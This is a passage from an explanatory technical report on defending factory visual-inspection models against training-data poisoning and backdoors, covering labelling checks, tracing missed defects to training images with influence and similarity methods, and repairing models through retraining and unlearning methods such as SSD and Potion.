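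None of this stops a labeller from entering a wrong label, because the system signs and stores wrong labels too. To catch them, a plant needs a second label from someone who hasn't seen the first. Where sabotage is a concern, the second labeller should work for a different company, since in the one detailed case of sabotage the labellers had the same employer and the same grievance.

A plant that can't afford to label everything twice would miss every crack in the "good" folder if it rechecked only its 500 defects. A random sample of 300 images from that folder has about an 80% chance of containing at least one of the 50 mislabelled defects, and checking the flagged images should find many more. When two labellers disagree about a part, measuring it or cutting it open is better than a vote.

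### A test set that nobody can quietly edit

The plant should also keep a test set with verified labels, stored where the people who edit the training data can't change it. The test set needs enough examples of each important defect. If a poisoned model misses 20% of cracks of one type, a test with five images of that type has about a one-in-three chance of not revealing the problem, because the model catches all five. With 20 images, the chance is about 1%.

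Images can't reliably test the model if they are also in the training set, because the model may have memorized them. For the same reason, all frames from one weld should go in the same set, either training or test. Some of the test images should show cracks under stray light.

### Official guidance

Some of the advice in the NSA guide fits factories badly. It recommends anomaly detection to "identify and remove" suspicious data before training, but a plant that did this automatically could delete the rare defects it most needs. The guide also suggests that slow changes in a model's performance are probably due to natural drift in the data, while abrupt changes are more likely to be due to an attack. On an inspection line, a knocked lamp causes an abrupt change without an attack, and a backdoor causes no change until its trigger appears. The retraining loop, in which missed defects enter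 the next training set labeled as "good" parts, would look like slow drift even if someone had started it on purpose.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on bills of materials for AI, which are lists of what went into a system. According to Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems*, the list should record each dataset's origin, contents and statistical properties, and the tools used to create or modify it. The list also covers the system's models, including their versions, training methods and dependencies.

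A bill of materials is most useful to a plant that buys its inspection model from an integrator. If a public dataset or a set of pretrained weights turns out to be poisoned, the plant can check whether its model depends on it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* advises organisations that buy software, including AI software, to request one. But knowing that a dataset came from line 3 in March doesn't show whether its labels are right. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the G7's guidance on these lists calls them "not sufficient" for improving security along the supply chain.

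The G7 guidance is voluntary. In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis contrasts it with parallel obligations under the EU AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect, and says that following the guidance could help with some of them. A manufacturer in the EU would first have to establish whether those obligations apply to its inspection model.

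## Tracing a missed defect to the training images behind it

After deployment, a plant usually has a narrower problem than screening a whole dataset for anything suspicious. For example, a customer returns a cracked bracket, and someone finds the picture the line took of it. The plant then knows about one missed defect, but not which training images might have caused it to be missed.

The easiest check is to search the training set for images of the returned bracket. If the plant retrains on images of parts that passed inspection, the bracket's image may already be in the "good" folder, along with images of other cracked brackets from the same shift.

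With a memory-bank detector such as PatchCore, tracing is mostly a lookup. If the plant recorded which image each stored feature came from, it can open the image behind the feature nearest to the missed crack. It should then search the full training set for similar cracks, because PatchCore keeps only a subset of features. If the plant deletes one bad image and rebuilds the bank, features from a near-copy may replace the deleted ones.

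Each training image affects a classifier only by adjusting its weights. The classifier stores no examples to look up, so the plant has to estimate which images contributed to the missed defect.

### Influence functions

The direct way to measure an image's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the result changes. Doing this for every image in a dataset of 10,000 would take 10,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics that needs only the model already trained. It estimates how the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted for slightly more or less:

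I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- z is a training image with its label, and z_test is the escape with its correct label, "crack".
- θ stands for the trained model's weights, and L is the loss.
- ∇L, the gradient, lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The ᵀ turns the list on its side so that the product is a single number.
- H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change in the weights, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

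Each of the n training images has weight 1/n in the average loss, so removing one changes the loss on the escape by about −I/n. If I is positive, the image makes the escape more likely.

Suppose ten training images show nearly identical cracks, but six of them have the label "good". The model has a single weight θ and gives all ten the same probability of a crack, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Training settles at p = 0.4, the share labelled "crack", so a new crack of this type passes inspection. The loss on this new crack is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92.

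The gradient is p = 0.4 for an image labelled "good" and p − 1 = −0.6 for one labelled "crack", including the escape. H is p(1 − p) = 0.24. The influences are:

- wrongly labelled image: −(−0.6) × (1 ÷ 0.24) × 0.4 = 1.0
- correctly labelled image: −(−0.6) × (1 ÷ 0.24) × (−0.6) = −1.5

Removing one wrongly labelled image should therefore lower the loss on the escape by 0.10. Retraining on the other nine gives p = 4/9 and lowers the loss by 0.105, close to the estimate. The estimate is much less accurate for removing all six wrongly labelled images together. The six estimates add up to a drop of 0.6, but the loss would fall by 0.92, to zero. The formula is a linear approximation around the current weights, so its error grows as the plant removes more images.

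Koh and Liang tested the estimate on a simple model that recognises handwritten digits. For the 500 most influential training images, the predicted changes closely matched those from actual retraining.

### Why the estimate is fragile in deep networks

The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. A deep network's loss has many low points, and training usually stops before reaching one, so H may have no inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by replacing the inversion with statistics from randomly sampled weights. H is also enormous, with a trillion entries for a model with a million weights.

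A common fix is to approximate H and add a small constant to its diagonal, which makes it invertible. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the result then estimates how the model would change if training adjusted its fit to one image while penalising any move away from its current weights and outputs. This estimate is still informative, but it may not match what happens when a plant deletes the image and retrains the model from scratch.

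Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ranked training images by estimated influence and by the measured effect of leaving each one out and training further. They then computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. On handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 weights and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper network.

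On small everyday photographs, ResNet-50 reached 0.36 for the highest-loss test image but only 0.09 for one with a typical loss. A crack that a model confidently passes has a high loss, so missed defects may be among the easier cases to trace.

Part of the problem is that a single image rarely has much effect on the model. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. Training for two more passes on unchanged data lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679, enough to hide the effect of removing one photograph. Basu and colleagues suggest measuring groups of images instead. That would suit the weld videos, where removing one frame changes almost nothing because the next frame is nearly identical. An engineer could measure the influence of a whole weld, or of all the images one person labelled in a day.

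The order of the training images can also change how influential each one appears. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network twice on handwritten digits, changing only the order of two images of the digit 1. One of these images had a high influence when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. An engineer who deletes the 50 most influential images after one run might therefore have deleted a different 50 after another.

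The f-INE method measures an image's influence with a statistical test of whether someone could tell, from the model's behaviour, that training had included the image. The score is large only if the image's effect can be distinguished from the ordinary variation in training. The method takes a single training run but needs access to the weights at every update, so a plant whose model is already in use would have to train it again.

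Influence functions can still be useful when training is random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula can be justified without assuming a bowl-shaped loss if it describes how the whole range of possible training runs depends on the data. In practice, averaging the scores from several runs is probably safer than trusting one.

Ranking training images by influence may also work poorly for backdoors. An image that the model already fits almost perfectly has a tiny gradient, and so a low influence. Models quickly become confident about images with a trigger, which is the behaviour Zhao and Wressnegger's screen relies on, so these images could rank well down the list. Unusual but correctly labelled parts, which the model fits badly, could rank at the top.

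### Delta-Influence

*Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading influence estimates often fail to identify the poisoned images behind a model's abnormal behaviour. Its method, first posted in 2024, measures how each training image's influence changes when the test image changes.

One tracing method starts with a single test image that the poisoning affects and computes the influence of every training image on it. The method then transforms the test image in a way that should break its link to the poisoned images but leave its links to clean ones mostly intact, and computes the influences again. It flags the training images whose influence has fallen sharply.

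Suppose a weld frame shows a crack and a patch of light, and the model passes it. Each training image has a score, which is positive if the image supports the answer "good". A poisoned image might score 0.9, then fall to 0.1 once a transformation disrupts the patch of light. An image of an odd-looking but sound weld might also start at 0.9 but fall only to 0.85. The two images start with the same score, so the engineer tells them apart by the changes, −0.8 and −0.05. The engineer doesn't have to know what the trigger is, but at least one of the transformations has to disturb it.

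Li and colleagues tested Delta-Influence on three general image datasets, not on inspection images. They used three poisoning attacks, compared it with five other detection methods, and tried five ways of removing the influence of the flagged images, including unlearning. Delta-Influence led to the best removal in every setting, and retraining without the images it flagged effectively eliminated the poisoning. Delta-Influence needed only one affected test image, which matters to a plant that has had only one complaint.

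It is encouraging that a tracing method outperforms five others, but a plant also needs to know how complete and accurate its list of flagged images is. Suppose a dataset contains 50 poisoned images and a method flags 60 images, 45 of them poisoned. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are poisoned, is 75%. Its recall, or discovery share, is the share of poisoned images that it flags, which is 90%.

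Tracing that finds only a small share of the poisoned images can leave most of the attack in place. In the welding study, the wrong-label attack still hid more than half of the lit cracks when the number of poisoned frames was halved, so removing half of those frames would not have been enough. Low precision does less harm, as long as the wrongly flagged images show ordinary good parts and not rare defects.

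Delta-Influence may be less suited to plain label poisoning. If somebody moved 50 unaltered pictures of cracks to the "good" folder, the crack itself would link them to the escape. Blurring the crack would weaken that link and the link to correctly labelled cracks equally, but the method relies on the influence of clean images barely changing. It may work better to apply Dey and Islam's nearest-neighbour check to the escape and read the labels of the most similar training images.

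A dishonest model supplier could also interfere with the trace. *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2026) showed, in tests on simple models only, that someone who can alter a model can change which training data appear influential. A plant that suspects its supplier should train its own model on the same data and use that model to trace the missed defect.

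### Tracing by similarity

Other methods compare image features instead of estimating influence. In *PIFC-CLD*, Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues (2026) take all the training images of the class that the model wrongly chose, divide them into two clusters, and attribute the error to the cluster whose centre is closer to the misclassified image. They report 99% precision and 95% recall on small everyday photographs, against one clean-label attack that places altered images around the target in feature space. One passage of the paper reverses the rule and chooses the farther cluster, so a plant that copies the method should take care.

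The clustering step also divides the images into two groups even when none are poisoned, so the method always flags one group as suspect. On a production line, the "good" images might split by lamp or supplier, and the method would then flag thousands of clean images.

The scarcity of defects makes tracing harder, as it does screening. *Poison Forensics* (PF) repeatedly clusters the training images and removes the groups that are not responsible for the error, while GAS uses a rescaled influence estimate. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that both performed less well when the training data were unbalanced. They would probably also perform less well at a plant with 19 good images for every defective one.

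That paper's own method is for models that several sites train together. The server stores some of the intermediate models and the updates each site sent. After a misclassification, it uses them to identify the responsible sites, which can then search their own data.

### What the plant must have kept

All these methods need the picture of the missed defect, and most also need the model's weights and the exact training set. Many plants will lack at least one of these. A customer may return a part months after the line photographed it, so the plant must still have the picture and a serial number that links the part to it. Storage space is rarely a good reason to delete pictures, since 2,000 pictures a day at 2 MB each come to about 1.5 TB a year.

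If an integrator trained the model, the contract should give the plant access to the weights and the training data. The numbered dataset versions from the previous section show which images the model learned from. The append-only log that the NSA guide recommends links a suspicious image to the account that added or relabelled it. That account's other changes are worth checking too.

### Telling poisoning from drift, dirt and new defects

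A method that ranks training images will produce a ranking even if none of them caused the escape. The crack may be of a type the plant has never photographed, or a smear on the lens may have hidden it. The parts or the pictures may have changed gradually since training (drift), perhaps because a lamp is ageing. The miss may also be an ordinary error, since even a clean model misses a few cracks.

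Before tracing a missed defect to training images, an engineer can run the original picture of the part through earlier versions of the model, using the same threshold each time. Cleaning the lens, checking the lamp and photographing the returned part again also help.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Earlier versions catch the crack and the current one passes it | Something changed in the training data or the training procedure |
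| Every version passes the old picture but catches the crack in the new one | The camera, lens or lighting |
| Every version passes both pictures, and the training set has no similar defect | A new type of defect |
| Every version passes both pictures, and similar defects have the label "good" | Wrong labels older than the oldest saved model |

For the case in the top row, the plant can limit its search to images it added or relabelled between the last model version that caught the crack and the first that missed it. For the case in the third row, the plant has no images to remove and needs to collect and label examples of the new defect.

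Training randomness can produce the result in the top row, because a model may miss a borderline crack after one training run and catch it after another on the same data. Inspection models are often small enough to train several times. Suppose five models trained on version 12 of the dataset all catch the crack, and five trained on version 13 all miss it. If the version made no difference, the chance of all five misses falling on version 13 would be 1 in 252.

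A case that fits the second row may still involve a backdoor, because if stray light was the trigger, the new picture may lack it. The old picture is better evidence. If a model trained before the suspect images arrived finds the crack in it, the light didn't hide the crack, and the later training data are the more likely cause. A plant with no such model can train one on images it has checked by hand, including some with stray light.

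A plant can detect drift by photographing the same few good and defective reference parts every week. If the pictures start to look different, the camera or lighting has drifted. If the pictures stay the same but the scores of new parts shift, the new parts have probably changed.

Once replay points to the training data, the plant can also narrow the search by retraining. If it added 64 batches of images between two versions of the model, it can leave out half of them, retrain, check whether the model still misses the defect, and keep halving the suspect group. Six rounds are enough to find one bad batch. This works poorly if the poisoned images are spread over many batches, because either half may contain enough of them to make the model miss the defect.

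### A test on inspection images

Results from general photographs may not hold on a production line, where nearly every image looks alike and defects are rare. A useful test would use a dataset like the one with 10,000 images and 500 defects, and poison 50 images in several ways: moving cracks to the "good" folder, adding a patch of light to mislabelled cracks, and adding the same patch to correctly labelled sound welds. It would also include an object detector trained on labels with missing or shrunken boxes.

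The researchers would test each tracing method with one escape and then with five, repeating both tests over several training runs. They would report precision, the discovery share, and the escape rate after retraining, measured separately for each defect type on parts outside the training set.

Tests of a tracing method should also include missed defects that no poisoned image caused. The cause might be a smeared lens, an ageing lamp, a new kind of crack, or an ordinary mistake by a model trained on clean data. In each of these cases, the method should return an empty list. If it returns 60 images with high confidence instead, the plant could delete good data, accuse an innocent labeller, and leave the real cause unfixed.

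## Removing poison from a trained model when only part of it is known

A plant that traces a missed defect usually finds only some of the bad images. In the dataset of 10,000 images where somebody labelled 50 cracks "good", suppose the plant has found 40, a discovery share of 80%. The model was trained on all 50 and is still inspecting parts, so the plant has to undo the effect of all 50, including the ten it hasn't found.

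### Retraining and sharding

The most reliable way to remove an image's influence is to delete the image and train a new model from scratch on the rest. Researchers call this exact unlearning. Training is partly random, so the definition compares whole ranges of possible models. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, a comparison of 23 unlearning methods, require that:

distance between P(unlearned model) and P(model trained without the flagged data) = 0

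Here P is the probability distribution of the model's weights.

Sharding reduces the retraining needed for exact removal. An engineer splits the training set into, say, five shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the five predictions for every new part. To remove an image, the engineer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

In the MUBox tests, Li and colleagues removed 1,000 of 50,000 everyday photographs from a system with five shards. This took 96.5% as long as full retraining, probably because every shard contained some of them. Sharding had also reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 83.8% before the removal, since each model was trained on only a fifth of the data.

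The 50 mislabelled cracks would cause the same problem. If they are spread randomly over five shards, the chance that a particular shard contains none is about 1 in 70,000. A plant could shard by labeller or by week instead, so that one bad batch affects only one shard. But each model would then have only about 100 defects to learn from.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning changes the weights of the existing model directly. The result only has to be close to a retrained model:

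P(unlearned model) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model) + δ

This must hold for every set of possible models. If ε and δ are small, nobody can reliably tell the two kinds of model apart, and if both are zero, the removal is exact.

Most methods for deep networks have not been proven to meet this condition, so researchers have to test them. Fine-tuning continues training on only the remaining images, in the hope that the model forgets the flagged ones. Gradient ascent reverses the training updates on the flagged images to raise the model's loss on them. SCRUB trains the model to give outputs that differ from the original model's on the flagged images but stay close to them on the rest.

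Both definitions treat a model retrained without the flagged data as the ideal. This suits privacy, the main reason for developing unlearning, because a person who asks a company to delete her photographs can specify which ones. With poisoning, the flagged images are only the ones somebody has found. A model retrained on the rest still learns from the undiscovered poison, so an unlearning method could match this ideal perfectly and leave the backdoor in place.

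### Why retraining brings the backdoor back

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) named this problem corrective unlearning in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten equal classes. They added a small white trigger to the corner of 500 images (1%) and gave all 500 the same label. They then tested several unlearning methods, identifying a random 10% to 100% of the poisoned images for each. A method succeeded if the repaired model correctly classified new images that contained the trigger.

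Retraining brought no improvement when less than 80% of the poisoned images had been found, and even 80% was not enough. After the researchers deleted 400 of the 500 poisoned images, the new model learned the same backdoor from the remaining 100 (0.2% of the dataset).

In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, 5,000 images in all. This time, retraining improved the model steadily as a larger share of the mislabeled images was discovered.

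The difference probably comes from the images that remain after the deletion:

| Discovery share | Wrong labels among remaining trigger images | Wrong labels among remaining cats |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 40% | 100% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 100% | 16.7% |

Each deleted cat with the label "dog" leaves the correctly labelled cats in a larger majority. The trigger images have no such majority to help them, because every one that remains has the attacker's label and no other image contradicts it. (Retraining did work in the Delta-Influence tests, presumably because that method had flagged nearly all the poison.)

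A plant may therefore do better to correct the labels of the poisoned images it finds than to delete the images. Suppose it finds 300 of 500 trigger images. If it deletes them, the 200 trigger images that remain all have the wrong label. If it corrects them, 300 trigger images have the right label and 200 the wrong one, so most no longer link the trigger to the wrong label. Retraining might then work even if the plant finds far less than 80% of the poisoned images. Goel and colleagues didn't test this because correct labels are often unavailable, but in a factory somebody can usually see the crack in the image. Correction can't help against a clean-label attack, where the labels are already right.

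If the plant deletes the images, it can use them to test the new model, which was not trained on them. If the new model still classifies the 40 deleted cracks as "good", the training set probably contains more like them.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

One of the methods that Goel and colleagues tested, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), removed the backdoor even when only a small share of the poisoned images had been flagged. SSD, developed by Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, shrinks the weights that matter much more to the flagged images than to the others, without further training.

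For each weight, SSD computes two importances: F for the flagged images and R for the rest. A weight's importance is the average squared gradient of the loss, which is large if a small change to the weight would change the loss a lot. The update rule is:

- if F > α × R, new weight = β × old weight, where β is the smaller of λ × R ÷ F and 1
- otherwise, the weight stays the same

The setting α determines how lopsided a weight's importance must be before SSD changes it, and λ determines how much SSD shrinks it.

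Suppose α is 10 and λ is 1. A weight of 0.8 has an importance of 40 for the flagged images and 0.5 for the rest. The ratio is 80, which is above 10, so SSD multiplies the weight by 0.5 ÷ 40 = 0.0125, which reduces it to 0.01. Another weight has importances of 6 and 3, a ratio of 2, so SSD leaves it unchanged.

With only 50 of the 500 poisoned images identified, SSD restored correct answers on images with the trigger. The model had learned the same rule from all 500 images, and that rule seems to depend on a small number of weights, so 50 examples were enough to locate them. SSD also doesn't train on the remaining images, so the model couldn't relearn the rule from the 450 undiscovered ones. SSD took less than two minutes, compared with 50 minutes for retraining.

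However, the repair reduced accuracy on images without the trigger by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. None of the other methods reduced this accuracy on these backdoored models.

SSD failed completely on the cats and dogs, at every discovery share. To find out why, Goel and colleagues compared the ratios of F to R in the two experiments. The backdoor had produced a few weights with extreme ratios, some around 800, but after the label swap no ratio reached 200. The confusion between cats and dogs was apparently spread over many weights that the model also needed to classify ordinary cats and dogs.

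### Cracks labelled "good"

Moving pictures of cracks to the "good" folder is more like the cat and dog experiment than the backdoor. The pictures contain no trigger, so the model processes them with mostly the same weights it uses for correctly labelled cracks.

Dampening could even make such a model worse, because defects are rare. Suppose a weight helps the model recognise cracks, and its importance is 40 for any picture of a defect and 0.5 for any picture of a good part. The plant flags its 40 mislabelled cracks, so F is 40. About 4.5% of the remaining images show correctly labelled defects, so R is roughly 2.3. The ratio is about 17, so with α at 10, SSD would shrink a weight that the model uses to recognise cracks. Real importances are less uniform, and none of these studies tested dampening on inspection images. A plant that tries it should then check the escape rate for every type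 of defect.

Correcting labels and retraining looks like a better remedy here, even when the plant has found only some of the wrong labels. Suppose a type of crack has 80 training images, 50 of them labelled "good", and the plant finds 15 of the 50. Deleting those 15 leaves 35 of 65 images (54%) with the wrong label, while correcting them leaves 35 of 80 (44%). Wrong labels do most harm where they are in the majority, so correcting the 15 could be enough to change the model's answer when deleting them might not be.

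Many inspection models also have an advantage over models with ten or 100 classes because they have only two. Goel and colleagues repeated the backdoor experiment on PCam, a collection of lymph node scans that a model classifies as showing cancer or not. SCRUB worked well on the scans even when little of the poison had been found, whereas on everyday photographs it had needed most of the poison to be found. When there are only two classes, moving the model away from the wrong answer moves it towards the right one.

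SCRUB might therefore suit a classifier with only two labels, "good" and "defective". It might also work with several defect types, because a model that no longer classifies a defective part as "good" will reject it even if it predicts the wrong defect. But the PCam experiment used a trigger, so it doesn't show that SCRUB would work for label poisoning without one.

### Potion and the choice of settings

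The results of dampening depend heavily on α and λ. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations for each case and chose the one with the highest average of two numbers, the accuracy on a validation set and the share of flagged images for which the model's answer had changed. They couldn't choose by accuracy alone, because the most accurate model might still have the backdoor.

For example, suppose one setting gives 92% accuracy but changes the answer for only 5% of the flagged images, which gives a score of 48.5. A stronger setting gives 88% accuracy and changes 95% of the answers, so it scores higher, at 91.5, despite being less accurate.

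*Potion*, published in 2024, makes dampening less sensitive to outliers and adds a faster search for its settings. Dampening that is too weak leaves the backdoor working, while dampening that is too strong damages the model's other abilities. The flagged images can help find a strength between the two, because the model gives the attacker's answer on them while the backdoor works and does so less often once the dampening is strong enough to disable it. The search can test many settings at the same time, and an engineer doesn't need to know how many images are poisoned or have a clean set of remaining data.

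The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the whole dataset poisoned:

| Method | Poison healed | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Potion | 93.72% | 1.41 points |
| SSD | 83.41% | 5.68 points |
| Retraining without the discovered poison | 40.68% | – |

Retraining looks better here than in the earlier backdoor experiment, where it made no difference when less than 80% of the poison was known. The 40.68% is probably an average over many cases, including some in which nearly all the poison was known, so it doesn't mean that retraining would remove 40% of the backdoor for a plant that has found half of its poisoned images.

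Potion's 1.41-point drop in accuracy is small for a balanced photo dataset, but on a production line where defects are rare, a drop of that size could include many more missed defects.

Flagged images in a factory include clean ones, which can make Potion damage the model more and remove less of the poison. The screen in the earlier example flagged 244 images, only 45 of them poisoned. Suppose a trigger weight has a ratio of 80 when the flagged set contains only poison. If the weight is as important for the 199 clean images as for the rest of the data, the ratio falls to about 16, and a threshold of 50 would miss the weight. Lowering the threshold to 10 would catch it, along with many weights that the model needs for ordinary work. Spending an hour removing clean images from the flagged set first would probably help more than using a cleverer unlearning method.

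In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, every flagged image was poisoned. The researchers also assumed that the flagged images were a random sample of all the poison, as if somebody had found them by checking a random part of the dataset. Finding five of 50 poisoned images this way would mean checking about 1,000 of the 10,000 images. Tracing a single escape is quicker but tends to find images that resemble that escape. If the attacker used two triggers, all the flagged images might contain the same one, and dampening would leave the other in place.

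### When every poisoned image is known

Unlearning can fail even when all the poison is known. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods with a complete list of the poisoned images, and none consistently matched retraining. The image tests used CIFAR-10 with 1.5% to 2.5% of the dataset poisoned. Each method could use up to 10% of the original training computation.

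One of the attacks tried to make the model misclassify a single chosen test image. The researchers slightly changed the pixels of 750 training images, whose labels remained correct. They calculated these changes so that training on the images would push the model towards the wrong answer on the chosen one. The attack worked on only about 30% of the test images they tried, but where it worked, it was hard to undo. Fine-tuning preserved accuracy but removed little or none of the poison. Gradient ascent removed some of it, but accuracy fell by well over 10 points.

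Another attack was designed to lower the model's accuracy on all images. With 1,250 poisoned images, accuracy was 69.6%. Fine-tuning for ten passes through the clean data raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. A plant might accept that as a temporary repair, and it is a better result than the paper's title suggests. But fine-tuning only the last few layers lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 63.8%.

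Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simple linear models. First, poison moves the weights further than the same number of ordinary images would, so undoing it takes more steps than the computing budget allows. Second, the poison moves the weights in a direction that clean images hardly affect. Suppose poison has moved a model one step east and four steps north, and fine-tuning on clean images can move it only east or west. Fine-tuning will then undo the step east but not the four steps north.

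They also used a test that looks for traces of the deleted data, whether or not these do any harm. They added random noise to some training images, and after unlearning they measured whether the model still reacted to that exact noise:

score = (g · ξ) ÷ (s × ‖g‖)

Here ξ is the noise added to an image, s is its standard deviation, and g is the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel of the original image. If the model retains nothing of the noise, the scores average zero. In one test, a noisy form of fine-tuning reduced the magnitude of the average only from 0.35 to 0.23. This failure matters for privacy, but the noise barely affects accuracy, so an inspection model could fail the test and still detect every crack.

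Results were much better in the MUBox tests. Li and colleagues added a small patch to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of the dataset, and gave them all the same label. They gave each removal method the full list of poisoned images. All but five methods removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. One of the five, FCS, preserved accuracy but left an attack success rate of 35%, where about 10% would mean complete removal. Another made the model assign the attacker's label to nearly every image.

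When the researchers swapped labels between pairs of classes instead, different methods did best. FCS was among the most effective, while SSD could not remove the wrong labels without reducing accuracy. Some methods restored accuracy on the affected classes, but the repaired models still gave the mislabelled training images their false labels, so measuring accuracy alone would not have shown that the repair was incomplete.

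| Test | Poisoned images | Share known | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Visible trigger, wrong label | 10–100% | SSD worked from 10%; retraining needed more than 80% |
| Goel and colleagues | Labels swapped between two classes | 10–100% | SSD failed; retraining improved steadily |
| Li and colleagues (MUBox) | Visible trigger, wrong label | 100% | Most methods worked |
| Li and colleagues (MUBox) | Labels swapped between pairs of classes | 100% | Several methods worked; SSD reduced accuracy |
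| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Subtle pixel changes, correct label | 100% | No method matched retraining |

The type of attack explains much of the disagreement. A fixed patch with a wrong label teaches the model a simple rule, which dampening can locate. The pixel changes in the last row were different for each image and had no common trigger, so there may be no small group of weights to shrink. Pawelczyk and colleagues also attribute the conflict with earlier successes of SSD to the kind of attack, because theirs were designed more carefully to do harm. (The earlier tests did go beyond a fixed patch, and included a trigger that moved and a wave pattern laid over the whole image.)

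The discovery share explains why retraining is the best method in some rows and nearly useless in another. If the list is complete, retraining removes all the poison by definition. If many trigger images are missing, retraining can teach the model the backdoor again, and a method that doesn't train on the remaining data has an advantage.

None of the tests closely matches the clean-label attack on the laser welds, which combined a visible patch of light with correct labels, so dampening would have to be tested on it. Dampening might remove the attack if the model relies on a few weights to recognise the light. But the researchers also changed the contrast of the frames, and the model may rely on many weights to recognise that change.

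### Devices that no longer hold the training data

Fine-tuning and SCRUB need the remaining training images, and SSD needs information about which weights matter for those images. The computer beside an inspection line may hold only the finished model. If a server elsewhere has the images, the plant can repair the model there and send the new weights to the line. The plant can't do this if the integrator has deleted the images or refuses to share them.

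*Probing then Editing* (Chen, Li and Tang, 2025) proposes a method for industrial devices that removes a whole class from a model, using only the original model and the data to be forgotten. The method alters each image of that class until the model is likely to classify it as something else, and records the new prediction. It then trains the model to give that prediction for the altered image, which breaks down the old class.

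A second training step protects the other classes. It takes the original model's probabilities for an unaltered image, sets the forgotten class's probability to zero and rescales the rest. If the model gave 70% to the forgotten class, 20% to a second and 10% to a third, the new targets are 0%, 67% and 33%. The method alternates between the two steps.

Chen and colleagues tested this on everyday photographs and on vibration measurements from machine bearings. On one bearing dataset with ten conditions, the model no longer recognised the forgotten condition at all, and its accuracy on the other nine was 92.0%, compared with 92.5% after retraining. On another dataset, the corresponding accuracies were 78.9% and 80.6%.

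These results are of limited use against poison. Mislabelled cracks are a small fraction of the class "good", and a plant can't delete that whole class, because the model would then reject every part. Chen and colleagues mention mislabelled defects in visual inspection as a use for unlearning but didn't test it. If a plant applied the protective step only to its 40 mislabelled cracks, the new targets would be sensible, because the probability of "good" would drop to zero and the defect classes would receive it instead. But the training would include no images of sound parts, so the model might start to reject those too.

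A plant could prepare for this by computing each weight's importance on the full training set before it installs the model. This produces only one number per weight, which an engineer could later use for dampening without the images. The numbers would include the influence of any undiscovered poison, but they should still be usable if that poison is a small share of the data.

*A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes how deletion requests can be abused, for instance to force repeated retraining, so a plant should require authorisation for them.

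### How researchers test backdoor defences

Researchers have mostly tested removal methods on images unlike those in a factory. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs.

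Image size alone could matter a lot for inspection. If a camera takes pictures 2,000 pixels wide, a crack 20 pixels across would be about a third of a pixel wide after the picture was shrunk to the 32-pixel width of CIFAR-10 images. A trigger in a real inspection image could likewise be far smaller, relative to the picture, than the patches in these tests.

Most of the papers tested only attacks with wrong labels, usually with simple visible patches. Few tested clean-label attacks or attackers who knew about the defence and tried to evade it. When Abad and colleagues ran some of the defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, many did substantially worse than their original papers reported.

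Nearly 60% of the defences work on a model after training. Fewer than 5% work before training or combine several stages, so researchers have worked much more on repairing poisoned models than on keeping poison out of the data. Hardly any of the papers report how much time, memory or computing power a defence needs, which makes it hard for a plant to judge whether it could use one.

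## Curation and removal compared on one production line

Repairing a model changes only how it classifies future parts. The parts it has already passed are packed, in transit or installed in other companies' machines, so a plant that compares curation with removal has to count those too.

Take the dataset of 10,000 images in which somebody labelled 50 cracks "good", and put a model trained on it to work. The figures for the line are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic:

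- The line makes 20,000 parts a day, and 0.5% of them (100 parts) are defective.
- A clean model misses 2% of the defects, and the poisoned model misses 12%.
- The plant notices the problem after 60 days.

extra escapes = 20,000 × 0.005 × (0.12 − 0.02) × 60 = 600

The poisoned model passes 12 defective parts a day, while a clean one would pass two. Over 60 days that makes 720 escapes, 600 of them due to the poison, and repairing the model does not recover those parts. After installation, the plant can most easily limit the extra escapes by noticing the poisoning sooner. If it notices after a week, there are 70 extra escapes instead of 600.

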